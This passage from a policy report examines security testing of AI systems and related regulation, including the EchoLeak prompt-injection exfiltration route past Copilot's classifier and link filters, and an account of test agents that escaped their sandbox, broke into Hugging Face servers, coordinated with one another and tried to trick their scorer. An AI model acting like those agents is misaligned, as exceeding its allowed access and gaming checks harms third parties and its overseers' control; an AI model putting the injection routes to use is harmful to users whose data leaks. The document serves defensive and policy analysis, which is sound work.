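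Under DORA, the authority attests that the firm carried out the test properly. There is no pass mark, so a firm can receive the attestation even if the testers reached every target. The firm must explain what caused each weakness, how and when it will fix it, and the risk of leaving it unfixed. This gives firms less reason to choose weak testers than a pass mark would, because a firm that does badly has to make repairs but doesn't lose its licence.

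DORA also allows pooled tests, in which several firms test a shared supplier together. This could suit a company that hosts the same language model for a dozen banks, because twelve separate attacks on its live service would be wasteful and might disrupt its other customers.

### What compulsory tests have found

DORA's threat-led tests follow the ECB's *TIBER-EU*, a framework from 2018. The British programme, CBEST, is older, and the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the programme's tenth anniversary.

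The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial institutions. The testers exploited many basic weaknesses, including unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and open file shares, and accounts with too much access. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring made some firms slow to notice the simulated attacks.

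These weaknesses matter for AI systems too, since the clinic assistant's mailbox password could easily end up in such a spreadsheet.

The assessments recorded 469 successful tactics, an average of about 36 per assessment. The Bank of England doesn't report how many tactics failed or how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so the figures don't give a success rate or show whether firms are improving.

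Similar problems had appeared before. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that firms had unpatched systems even though public lists of known flaws were available. The problems may recur because firms don't act on the tests, or because the programme tested different firms each year. To show which explanation is right, the regulators would have to publish results for the same firms over time.

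The evidence that compulsory tests reduce breaches is thin. The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective" but gives no breach figures for tested and untested firms. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway, because regulators choose the firms that attackers probably want most. Serious breaches are also rare. Suppose 5 per cent of untested firms had one each year and testing halved that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a one-year study would need:

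7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.025² ≈ 900 firms in each group

CBEST's 2025 report covers 13 tests. DORA is also too new to provide much evidence from repeat tests, since a firm that had its first threat-led test in 2025 isn't normally due for another until 2028.

There is good evidence that these tests find serious weaknesses in firms with large security budgets and close supervision. Whether this leads to fewer breaches depends on the repairs. The Bank of England advises firms to check that each repair reduces the risk, and to change testing companies between assessments because different testers use different methods.

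### Medical devices: evidence before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. Congress added section 524B to the law in December 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025), and since then the review has had to cover the security of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts even a USB port as the ability to connect.

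The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The law doesn't name penetration testing, but the FDA's guidance of February 2026 recommends it and asks for a report on:

- the testers' independence and expertise;
- the scope of the test;
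- its duration;
- the methods;
- the results.

If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should submit that company's original report, which makes it harder to leave out the worst findings. The manufacturer should also justify any decision not to fix a weakness, or to fix it later. The FDA recommends repeating the testing after release at intervals that match the risk, for example yearly.

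The guidance isn't binding and sets no minimum duration or pass mark, but a manufacturer that skips the penetration test must find another way to convince the FDA that its device is secure before selling it. Unlike a European bank, which stays open while it carries out its repair plan, the manufacturer may never get to sell the device if its security file is unconvincing.

The FDA has also begun to ask about attacks that a penetration test would miss. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes poisoning, evasion and model theft among its examples of risks that attackers could cause or worsen, according to Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about matters such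 as data poisoning, including some about products that don't connect to the internet.

### AI agents as penetration testers

AI agents can now do part of this work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes a study in which ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks the findings.

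They scored each valid finding for its severity and technical difficulty:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

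The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 scored almost three times as much in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, so the software around the model mattered a great deal. Two other agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. A developer who tested only the agents that refused would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

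The professionals and the agents missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a web console. ARTEMIS, which couldn't operate a graphical screen, reported minor faults in the same console and moved on. It also mistook some failed logins for successful ones. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

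When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each at least once. Its main difficulty was apparently choosing where to look, so leads from a person could make it considerably more useful.

The professionals' results also show the risk of relying on one tester. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, but no individual found more than 13, or about 27 per cent. Most weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports. More time would have helped, since a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks.

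The university's security staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The results therefore don't show whether an agent could stay hidden, which a threat-led test is designed to find out. The researchers also banned phishing and other deception of staff, so nobody tried the helpdesk calls that worked in CBEST.

The study probably understates what agents can do now, because its models date from 2025, well before OpenAI's Astra.

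### How often to test

ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. The better-performing version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the models. A member of the research team also watched every run, and if that person had cost $60 an hour, even the cheaper version would have cost more than a professional. Testing gets much cheaper only if one person can safely supervise many runs, or if the agents work on a copy of the system.

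With unsupervised runs on a copy, ten hours of the cheaper agent every week would cost about $9,500 a year. By comparison, three professionals working full-time for the 12 weeks of a threat-led attack would cost, at $60 an hour:

3 × 12 × 40 × $60 = $86,400

The real price would be higher, because the firm also pays for the intelligence provider, the testing company's overheads and its own control team.

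Frequent tests can be worthwhile even if each one finds little. Suppose a weakness appears at a random time, tests take place at intervals of T, and each test has an independent chance q of finding it. The average wait until discovery is:

T × (1/q − 1/2)

A yearly test with a one-in-four chance of finding a weakness takes 3.5 years on average to find it, while a weekly test with a one-in-ten chance takes 9.5 weeks. The weekly test loses this advantage if it keeps missing the same weaknesses, as an agent that can't operate a screen would. Automated tests therefore work best when run between tests by people, and both work better if the testers or tools change from time to time.

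Faster attackers also make long intervals between tests riskier. AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that only users of the best closed models have in January could be available to anyone by August, before the next yearly test and long before the next threat-led one.

A threat-led test that takes 60 weeks can't recur every few months, but smaller tests can follow changes to the system. DORA already requires clearing houses to assess vulnerabilities before they deploy new software. The hospital could similarly run an automated test whenever the software company updates the assistant or someone gives it access to another service, and hire people once a year to look for what the automated test misses.

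Most of the automated runs should use a copy of the system with invented patients, because an agent that attacks a live booking system could lock staff out or delete appointments. On the university's live network, the researchers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A hospital that lets an agent test its live systems needs the same controls and someone on duty to use them.

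## Incidents and outside reviews of testing in practice

Every test is based on a guess about what an attacker will try, and incidents help check those guesses. They are a poor basis for statistics because many stay secret or unnoticed. A cryptocurrency exchange can hardly hide a $6.3 billion loss, but a clinic whose assistant leaked ten laboratory reports might never find out. Researchers also tend to look for flaws in famous products, and incidents that testing prevented don't appear in the record. The cases below therefore show that certain weaknesses occur in practice, but not how common they are, and the right test for each is much easier to identify in hindsight.

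### An e-mail that made Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can read a user's e-mail and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider, without the user clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past three safeguards:

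- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The e-mail read like an ordinary request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them.
- The page could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

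The attack put the stolen data into the address of an image. The user's program loaded the image automatically, so the data left as soon as the answer appeared on screen.

Copilot had no tool for sending e-mail. A tester who checked only the tools that can send, change or delete something would have missed this route, as would the simple check suggested earlier for the hospital. The list of ways data can leave has to include anything that loads automatically when an answer is displayed. A better injection test would plant a code word in a private file and check whether it reaches a server the testers control. A penetration tester might have noticed the Teams service but thought it harmless, because without the injection nothing puts secrets into the address.

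Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the general pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. Microsoft had built defences against it, and Reddy and Gujral say the classifier would have caught a crude order to ignore all previous instructions. Copilot could therefore have scored well on a test that used a fixed list of crude injections. Finding EchoLeak required adapting the attack to each safeguard in turn.

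Microsoft completed the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail, which worked every time in repeated controlled tests. In ShadowLeak, the request to the attacker came from the agent's servers, so a customer monitoring its office network might not have seen it.

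### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The thieves who robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026 had been preparing since June. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a job at an invented company and gave the engineer a coding test that contained malware.

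According to Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers then used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems on 20 October. Nine days later they ran a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and then moved on to others.

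Constantin doesn't explain how the attackers got the AI tool to help, and the choice of test depends partly on that. If they planted instructions in something the tool read, a prompt-injection test might have found the weakness. If they gave it orders from the engineer's account, the tool may have worked as designed, and it would have passed an injection test. A penetration test that starts from an ordinary engineer's laptop would cover both cases. The testers would check what the tool can reach from there and whether an engineer needs that much access. The threat-led tests in European finance allow this starting point.

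Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new part of the theft. The rest was a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software. If Segal is right, ordinary security tests could have interrupted the theft at several points. Segal recommends an ordinary precaution too, running unknown code on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer.

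Segal adds that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it reveals the job search. An employer could test for this by sending its own staff fake job offers, but it might lose their trust.

### A fake repository and some blurred logos

A well-documented attack through poisoned training data is harder to find. Carlini and colleagues saw no sign of one in the two image collections they checked. Attackers have also used the AI supply chain to spread ordinary malware. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) reports that a repository posing as an OpenAI privacy tool reached first place on the trending list of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The repository contained malware that steals credentials. The security company HiddenLayer estimated that about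 244,000 users had downloaded and run it in roughly 36 hours. The number of victims may be much lower if the estimate rests on download counts, which include automated downloads and which an attacker has good reason to inflate.

A poisoning simulation would not have helped, because the harm came from running the download, not from anything a model had learned. A hash check would have confirmed only that the developer had received what the impostor uploaded. A more useful test is to open each new download on an isolated machine and watch what it does. A company could also plant a harmless lookalike repository where its developers might find it and count how many run it.

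The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied are still a good example of evasion. They used cropped and blurred images, which the detector's developer could have tested in an afternoon.

None of the four cases falls clearly under a rule that would have required the right test:

| Case | Who could have run the test | Duty to run it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft; customers could have sent harmless test e-mails | None under the AI Act for an office assistant |
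| Binance | Binance or hired penetration testers | Yearly tests under DORA, but only if a firm licensed in the EU ran the wallets |
| Fake repository | Companies whose staff download models; Hugging Face, by scanning uploads | None specific to such downloads |
| Phishing pages | The detector's developer | None |

Even DORA would have let the firm choose which test to run. When authorities pick firms for threat-led tests, they start from a list that does not include crypto exchanges, although an authority can add an exchange. The AI Act's provision on pre-trained components will apply only to high-risk systems, starting in December 2027. Copilot fell outside the high-risk tier because of what people use it for, although it could read most of what an office worker can read.

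### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, with no outside attacker involved. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the company had meant to contain the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal package server called Artifactory, which could download from the internet. Many sandboxes used the same login for it. The server therefore connected the agents to the internet and, because they could leave files on it, to one another.

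There were several warnings:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, withdrew the shared login and blocked the known flaws |
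| 7 July | | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again through a new flaw | |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset | |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the runs |

Hugging Face noticed the breach first and announced it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A penetration tester normally agrees with the system's owner on the targets and on a way to stop the test. Hugging Face had no such agreement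 because OpenAI never meant to test it.

The repair in early July resembles the first repair of the Go program KataGo. OpenAI closed the flaws that the agents had used, but within two days of the restart the agents had found another. Before restarting, the company could have tested the containment with a penetration test from inside the sandbox, in which a skilled person or an agent would try to reach a harmless server outside.

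OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models can do. This is good practice in a capability test, and the EU's code of practice provides for it. But it makes the most informative tests also the most dangerous to run, so a rule that requires stronger elicitation should also require stronger containment. The testing duties described earlier hardly cover how to keep a test from reaching other people, though they cover what to test at length.

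The choice of problems contributed too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set had 898 problems, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up, and the ones that reasoned longest tended to take the greatest risks. Testers could let agents declare a problem unsolvable, or cap the effort on problems that no model has solved. But a cap limits how much ability the test can detect, so it can't replace a secure sandbox.

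The escape also made the test results less reliable. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Because the agents shared notes, their runs were no longer independent trials. Many agents had also worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, so a high score would have reflected cheating.

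In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objects to the word "rogue". He thinks the agent did what it was asked to do and cheated to get there. The agents' written reasoning complicates this view a little, since one of them called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and kept considering it. The dispute matters less for containment, because a sandbox with no route to the internet works equally well whether an agent is cheating at its task or defying its instructions.

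OpenAI has since promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and regular automated security tests of its research systems. A hospital needs the same kind of isolation on a smaller scale. If it runs an automated attacker against a copy of the clinic's mailbox, the copy should have no connection to the real mail server, and its passwords should work nowhere else.

### What outsiders could review

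OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and gave them access that few outside testers get. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

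OpenAI's summary names the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the incident, but the outside team told Forlini that the agents already had a way to generate the answers. According to the team, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents believed that the scorer would check their method as well as the answer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their results.

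But OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, and most of the days before OpenAI found out. These events would be the most useful to a regulator trying to understand how a company manages dangerous tests. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of them, although the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings.

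Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can change. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the sandbox.

Routine testing has long had gaps like these. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed red-teaming in 2024 and found that exercises differed in their purpose, the system tested, the testers and their resources, and what the organisers disclosed afterwards. Some developers now publish much more, but the reports on prompt injection from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ so much in detail that a buyer still can't use them to compare the three companies.

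### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often write, in their reasoning before acting, that they may be in a test. This weakens tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether an agent would misuse a password it came across or lie about a mistake. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, but it may also behave worse. The ExploitGym agents, for example, reasoned at length about how to satisfy the scorer, which kept many of them attacking Hugging Face after they had their answers. Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model could underperform on purpose.

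Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters much less when the test is of whether an outsider's attack works. The clinic's image classifier can't suspect that a marked scan is a test, and a penetration test of the booking system may not involve a model at all. If a planted e-mail gets the assistant to forward a laboratory report, the weakness is real whatever the assistant suspected. A failed injection or jailbreak is slightly weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, since obviously invented patients might have made the model more careful than usual.

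Testers can make the patients and their letters more realistic. They can also compare runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test with runs in which it didn't. If the attack success rate is about the same in both groups, suspicion probably made little difference, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

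## Which tests should be mandatory, and for which systems

No law clearly required the test that would have caught EchoLeak, the e-mail attack that made Microsoft's office assistant leak files. Whether a law should have required it depends on what a compulsory test can achieve and how much it would burden everyone else. Proposals range from voluntary testing to letting a government block a model's release. Most of the recent ones come from the United States and cover only the most capable models.

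### Voluntary testing

Opponents of mandates worry about delay and politics. Thierer told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony* that American developers risk being squeezed between European regulation and state mandates. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned that government checks before release could slow innovation to Washington's pace, as Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, fears that a government with coercive powers would hold new models "hostage for political concessions". It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI, the federal testing centre, examine models before release since 2024. A Lawfare article adds that sharing models early helps companies avoid public anger and might prevent stricter rules.

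A developer with something to hide can decline voluntary testing. The legal forum Just Security considers this the main flaw in the executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary federal review of models with advanced hacking capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists notes that voluntary rules are quick to write, but that companies face no legal penalty for ignoring them and the public may learn little about how they work. The order's framework was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. Even when developers take part, their models may not be tested thoroughly. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models systematically.

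The federal scheme may not be voluntary in practice either. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks the scheme has become an approval regime in which nobody knows what a company must do to get a model cleared. If Ball is right, people who fear political interference should prefer a statute, which could at least set limits, deadlines and a right of appeal.

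Some proposals would reward testing without requiring it. Under California's SB 813, which did not pass in 2025, companies could have sought certification from an independent body to gain some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A weak certificate could protect a company from lawsuits by people its product harmed. Anthropic's proposals for federal law, described below, would give no such protection.

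Another objection is that the tests aren't good enough to base a law on. In an article, the office of Rep. Liccardo, a member of Congress, cites the "limited reliability of model testing" and calls for government to act as a referee instead of a regulator. This is a good argument against treating a clean result as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against a duty to look for flaws and fix them, because the flaws testers find are real even if they miss others.

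### A duty to be secure, with no test named

A law can require a system to be secure and let its developers choose the tests, as the EU does for high-risk systems. The best argument for this approach is that attacks change faster than laws. A 2018 law that listed specific tests would probably have covered tiny changes to images but not prompt injection.

Ball favours a version for AI companies in which government-certified auditors would check each company against its own published safety framework. As with the state laws, a company could make that check easy to pass by promising little.

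A House bill dated July 2026 and sponsored by Representative Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set a common standard. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion:

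1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

A model that brought its users billions of dollars in benefits would pass easily, although many people wouldn't accept that chance of such a disaster. The verifier would also have to estimate the probability, and because such failures are rare, a tenfold error would be hard to detect.

The bill deals better with outdated tests. An applicant for a licence must describe its methods and explain how they will keep pace with the technology. The department must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved falls short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report the problems they find.

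### Named tests without a pass mark

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the most capable models should undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards and recommend repairs, but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal clause by clause and finds that its "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. Khan accepts the main argument for this design, that no single government censor should stand between a company and its customers. Financial regulators also set no pass mark in their threat-led tests, which gives banks less reason to hire weak testers. But a bank's supervisor can insist on repairs afterwards, while publishing a warning about a weapons risk does not undo an attack.

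OpenAI's deadline rule makes the problem worse. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the duty would weaken as the evaluators got busier. Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which seems clearly better.

### Named tests with a pass mark

Sexton argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. Anthropic has proposed a way to do it. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's risk report. Under one of the options, a government agency could act if:

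- the developer had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court and forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk. These safeguards address much of the James Madison Institute's concern, although they leave the agency dependent on the evaluator's skill.

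The pass mark remains vague. A draft bill that Anthropic supports would let the government block a model only if it risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Besides these thresholds for the size of the harm, testers need to know what probability is too high, because almost any capable model carries some tiny risk of contributing to a disaster.

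Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even to evaluate hacking and weapons capabilities. Just Security, however, sees a testable criterion for hacking that is far less contested than help with a biological weapon. A legal threshold for hacking ability is therefore probably feasible sooner, but testing against it would measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold. China's standard shows that a regulator can already set numerical thresholds for refusals, though meeting them is little evidence that a model would withstand repeated attacks.

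The proposal comes from a company it would cover, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The thresholds would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Most start-ups would be exempt, but one that grew into a rival would have to pay for the tests just as it began to compete.

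### A baseline for every system

The standards body ETSI requires some security testing of almost every AI system, and OWASP's three levels add harder tests where more is at stake. The case for combining the two is that attackers don't choose targets by legal risk tier. EchoLeak, for example, affected an ordinary office product, and the same kind of weakness had already appeared in a dozen others.

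A mandatory baseline should probably cover only basic security flaws and the attacks that the system's design makes possible. Most AI systems can do little harm, so the objection to a baseline is its cost, but a small one would take little time. A developer that releases four versions a year and spends one day testing each would spend four working days a year. Requiring outside testers or a simulated poisoning attack for a spam filter would make the baseline a serious burden.

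### Do fixed tests invite training to the test?

A developer can train a model to pass a fixed set of attacks without being dishonest, because a team that studies its failures will naturally train the model on similar prompts. The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but an adaptive search succeeded in three-quarters of cases, so a good score on old attacks may mean little.

One remedy is to publish half of a test and keep the other half secret. Suppose each half has 250 prompts of similar difficulty, and the model fails on 2 published prompts and 30 secret ones:

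published half: 2 / 250 = 0.8%

secret half: 30 / 250 = 12%

The gap is a direct sign that the developer has fitted the model to the published half. The regulator can release the secret prompts after each round so outsiders can check the scoring, and it can write new ones for the next round. The federal order uses a classified process to measure hacking skills, which protects the questions but makes mistakes hard for outsiders to find. ARI's demand for openness is compatible with secret prompts, since the government could publish who must take the test, how it scores the answers and what follows from a bad result.

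A fixed test is still useful as a quick check after each update to see whether an old flaw has returned. It shouldn't be the only test for a system that faces skilled attackers.

### Should the tier follow use, capability or permissions?

The clinic's assistant is not classified as high-risk based on its use, as long as it only answers questions and books appointments. Its maker did not train the language model, so the duties that apply to the most capable models fall on another company. Yet the assistant can read laboratory reports and send e-mail, and anyone can send it messages.

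The American proposals don't fill this gap. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety covers only catastrophic risks and omits privacy, fraud and discrimination. Anthropic's framework likewise starts at 10^25 operations, though it suggests moving to a capability threshold as dangerous models come to need less compute to train. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which would be a mistake if dangerous models do come to need less compute.

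A tier based on permissions would work differently. An agent could enter it by having all three of these:

- it reads text that strangers can write;
- it can reach private data;
- it can send data out, even by loading an image.

The clinic's assistant has all three, a CV-screening program that returns only a score has the first two, and a film recommender might have only the second. An owner could take a system out of the tier by removing one of the permissions, which would often protect people better than the test.

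Permissions can change in a minute, so a regulator can't easily keep a list of the systems in this tier. The duty to test would have to fall on the deployer as well as the provider, and apply whenever someone connects a new tool. It would also cover many office assistants. That is tolerable if the required test is small, such as planting harmless instructions in a copy of the mailbox, but not if every small business needs a team of experts. Use and capability would still matter, because a CV screener can treat people unfairly and a frontier model can help build a weapon without access to anyone's mailbox.

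### Must testers be independent, and who pays?

Companies usually hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest because they can choose lenient ones. Khan recommends rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. Anthropic's framework includes several options for preventing "evaluator shopping": a government rating for evaluators, random assignment of the best ones, and a common fund paid for by the industry. The draft bill Anthropic supports would be weaker, because it would let a company pay its evaluator directly as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

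Khan questions whether private evaluators are the right choice at all. A scheme of licensed assessors makes sense when there are too many products for officials to check, as with cloud services for the US government. With roughly five frontier developers, government staff could do the work, and might find it easier to stay independent. Money is one obstacle. If CAISI spent its whole budget on five developers, it would have:

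$15 million / 5 = $3 million per developer per year

Khan estimates that another House draft, by Obernolte and Representative Trahan, implies about $100 million a year, or $20 million per developer on the same basis. Hiring staff is a bigger problem than computing costs, because the best testers can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Many testers would come from those companies, so the government would need rules on conflicts of interest. An evaluator who holds a copy of a model without its safeguards also becomes a target for thieves, and Anthropic would require security that matches this risk.

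For an office agent, the customer is often the most practical independent tester. A hospital, for example, could lose patients' records if its agent is weak, so it has little reason to test the vendor's product leniently. The customer still needs enough access to run the tests and a contractual right to have flaws fixed.

### Protecting outside researchers

Independent researchers can also find flaws, at little cost to the developer. But they risk losing their accounts or even being sued, because testing often breaks a service's terms of use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They acknowledge that their description of the problem is skewed because it omits people who were too worried to start.

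They asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). To qualify, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a company suspended an account by mistake, the researcher could appeal and get it back.

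Longpre and colleagues propose that protection depend on what a person did, so a criminal who broke the rules could not claim it afterwards by posing as a researcher. To protect researchers' accounts, universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Its promises could not protect anyone from criminal charges, so testing for illegal images would still need government action.

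Adoption of safe harbours has been partial and mostly voluntary. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though its scope remained unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, still described companies as implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose safety flaws. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from a law against bypassing digital locks. An official said the research was "not within the scope" of that law (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

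The refusal helped researchers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the office believes that jailbreak prompts, prompt injections and new accounts opened after a ban don't by themselves break the law on digital locks. Researchers may still face claims under other laws, including the main US law against hacking.

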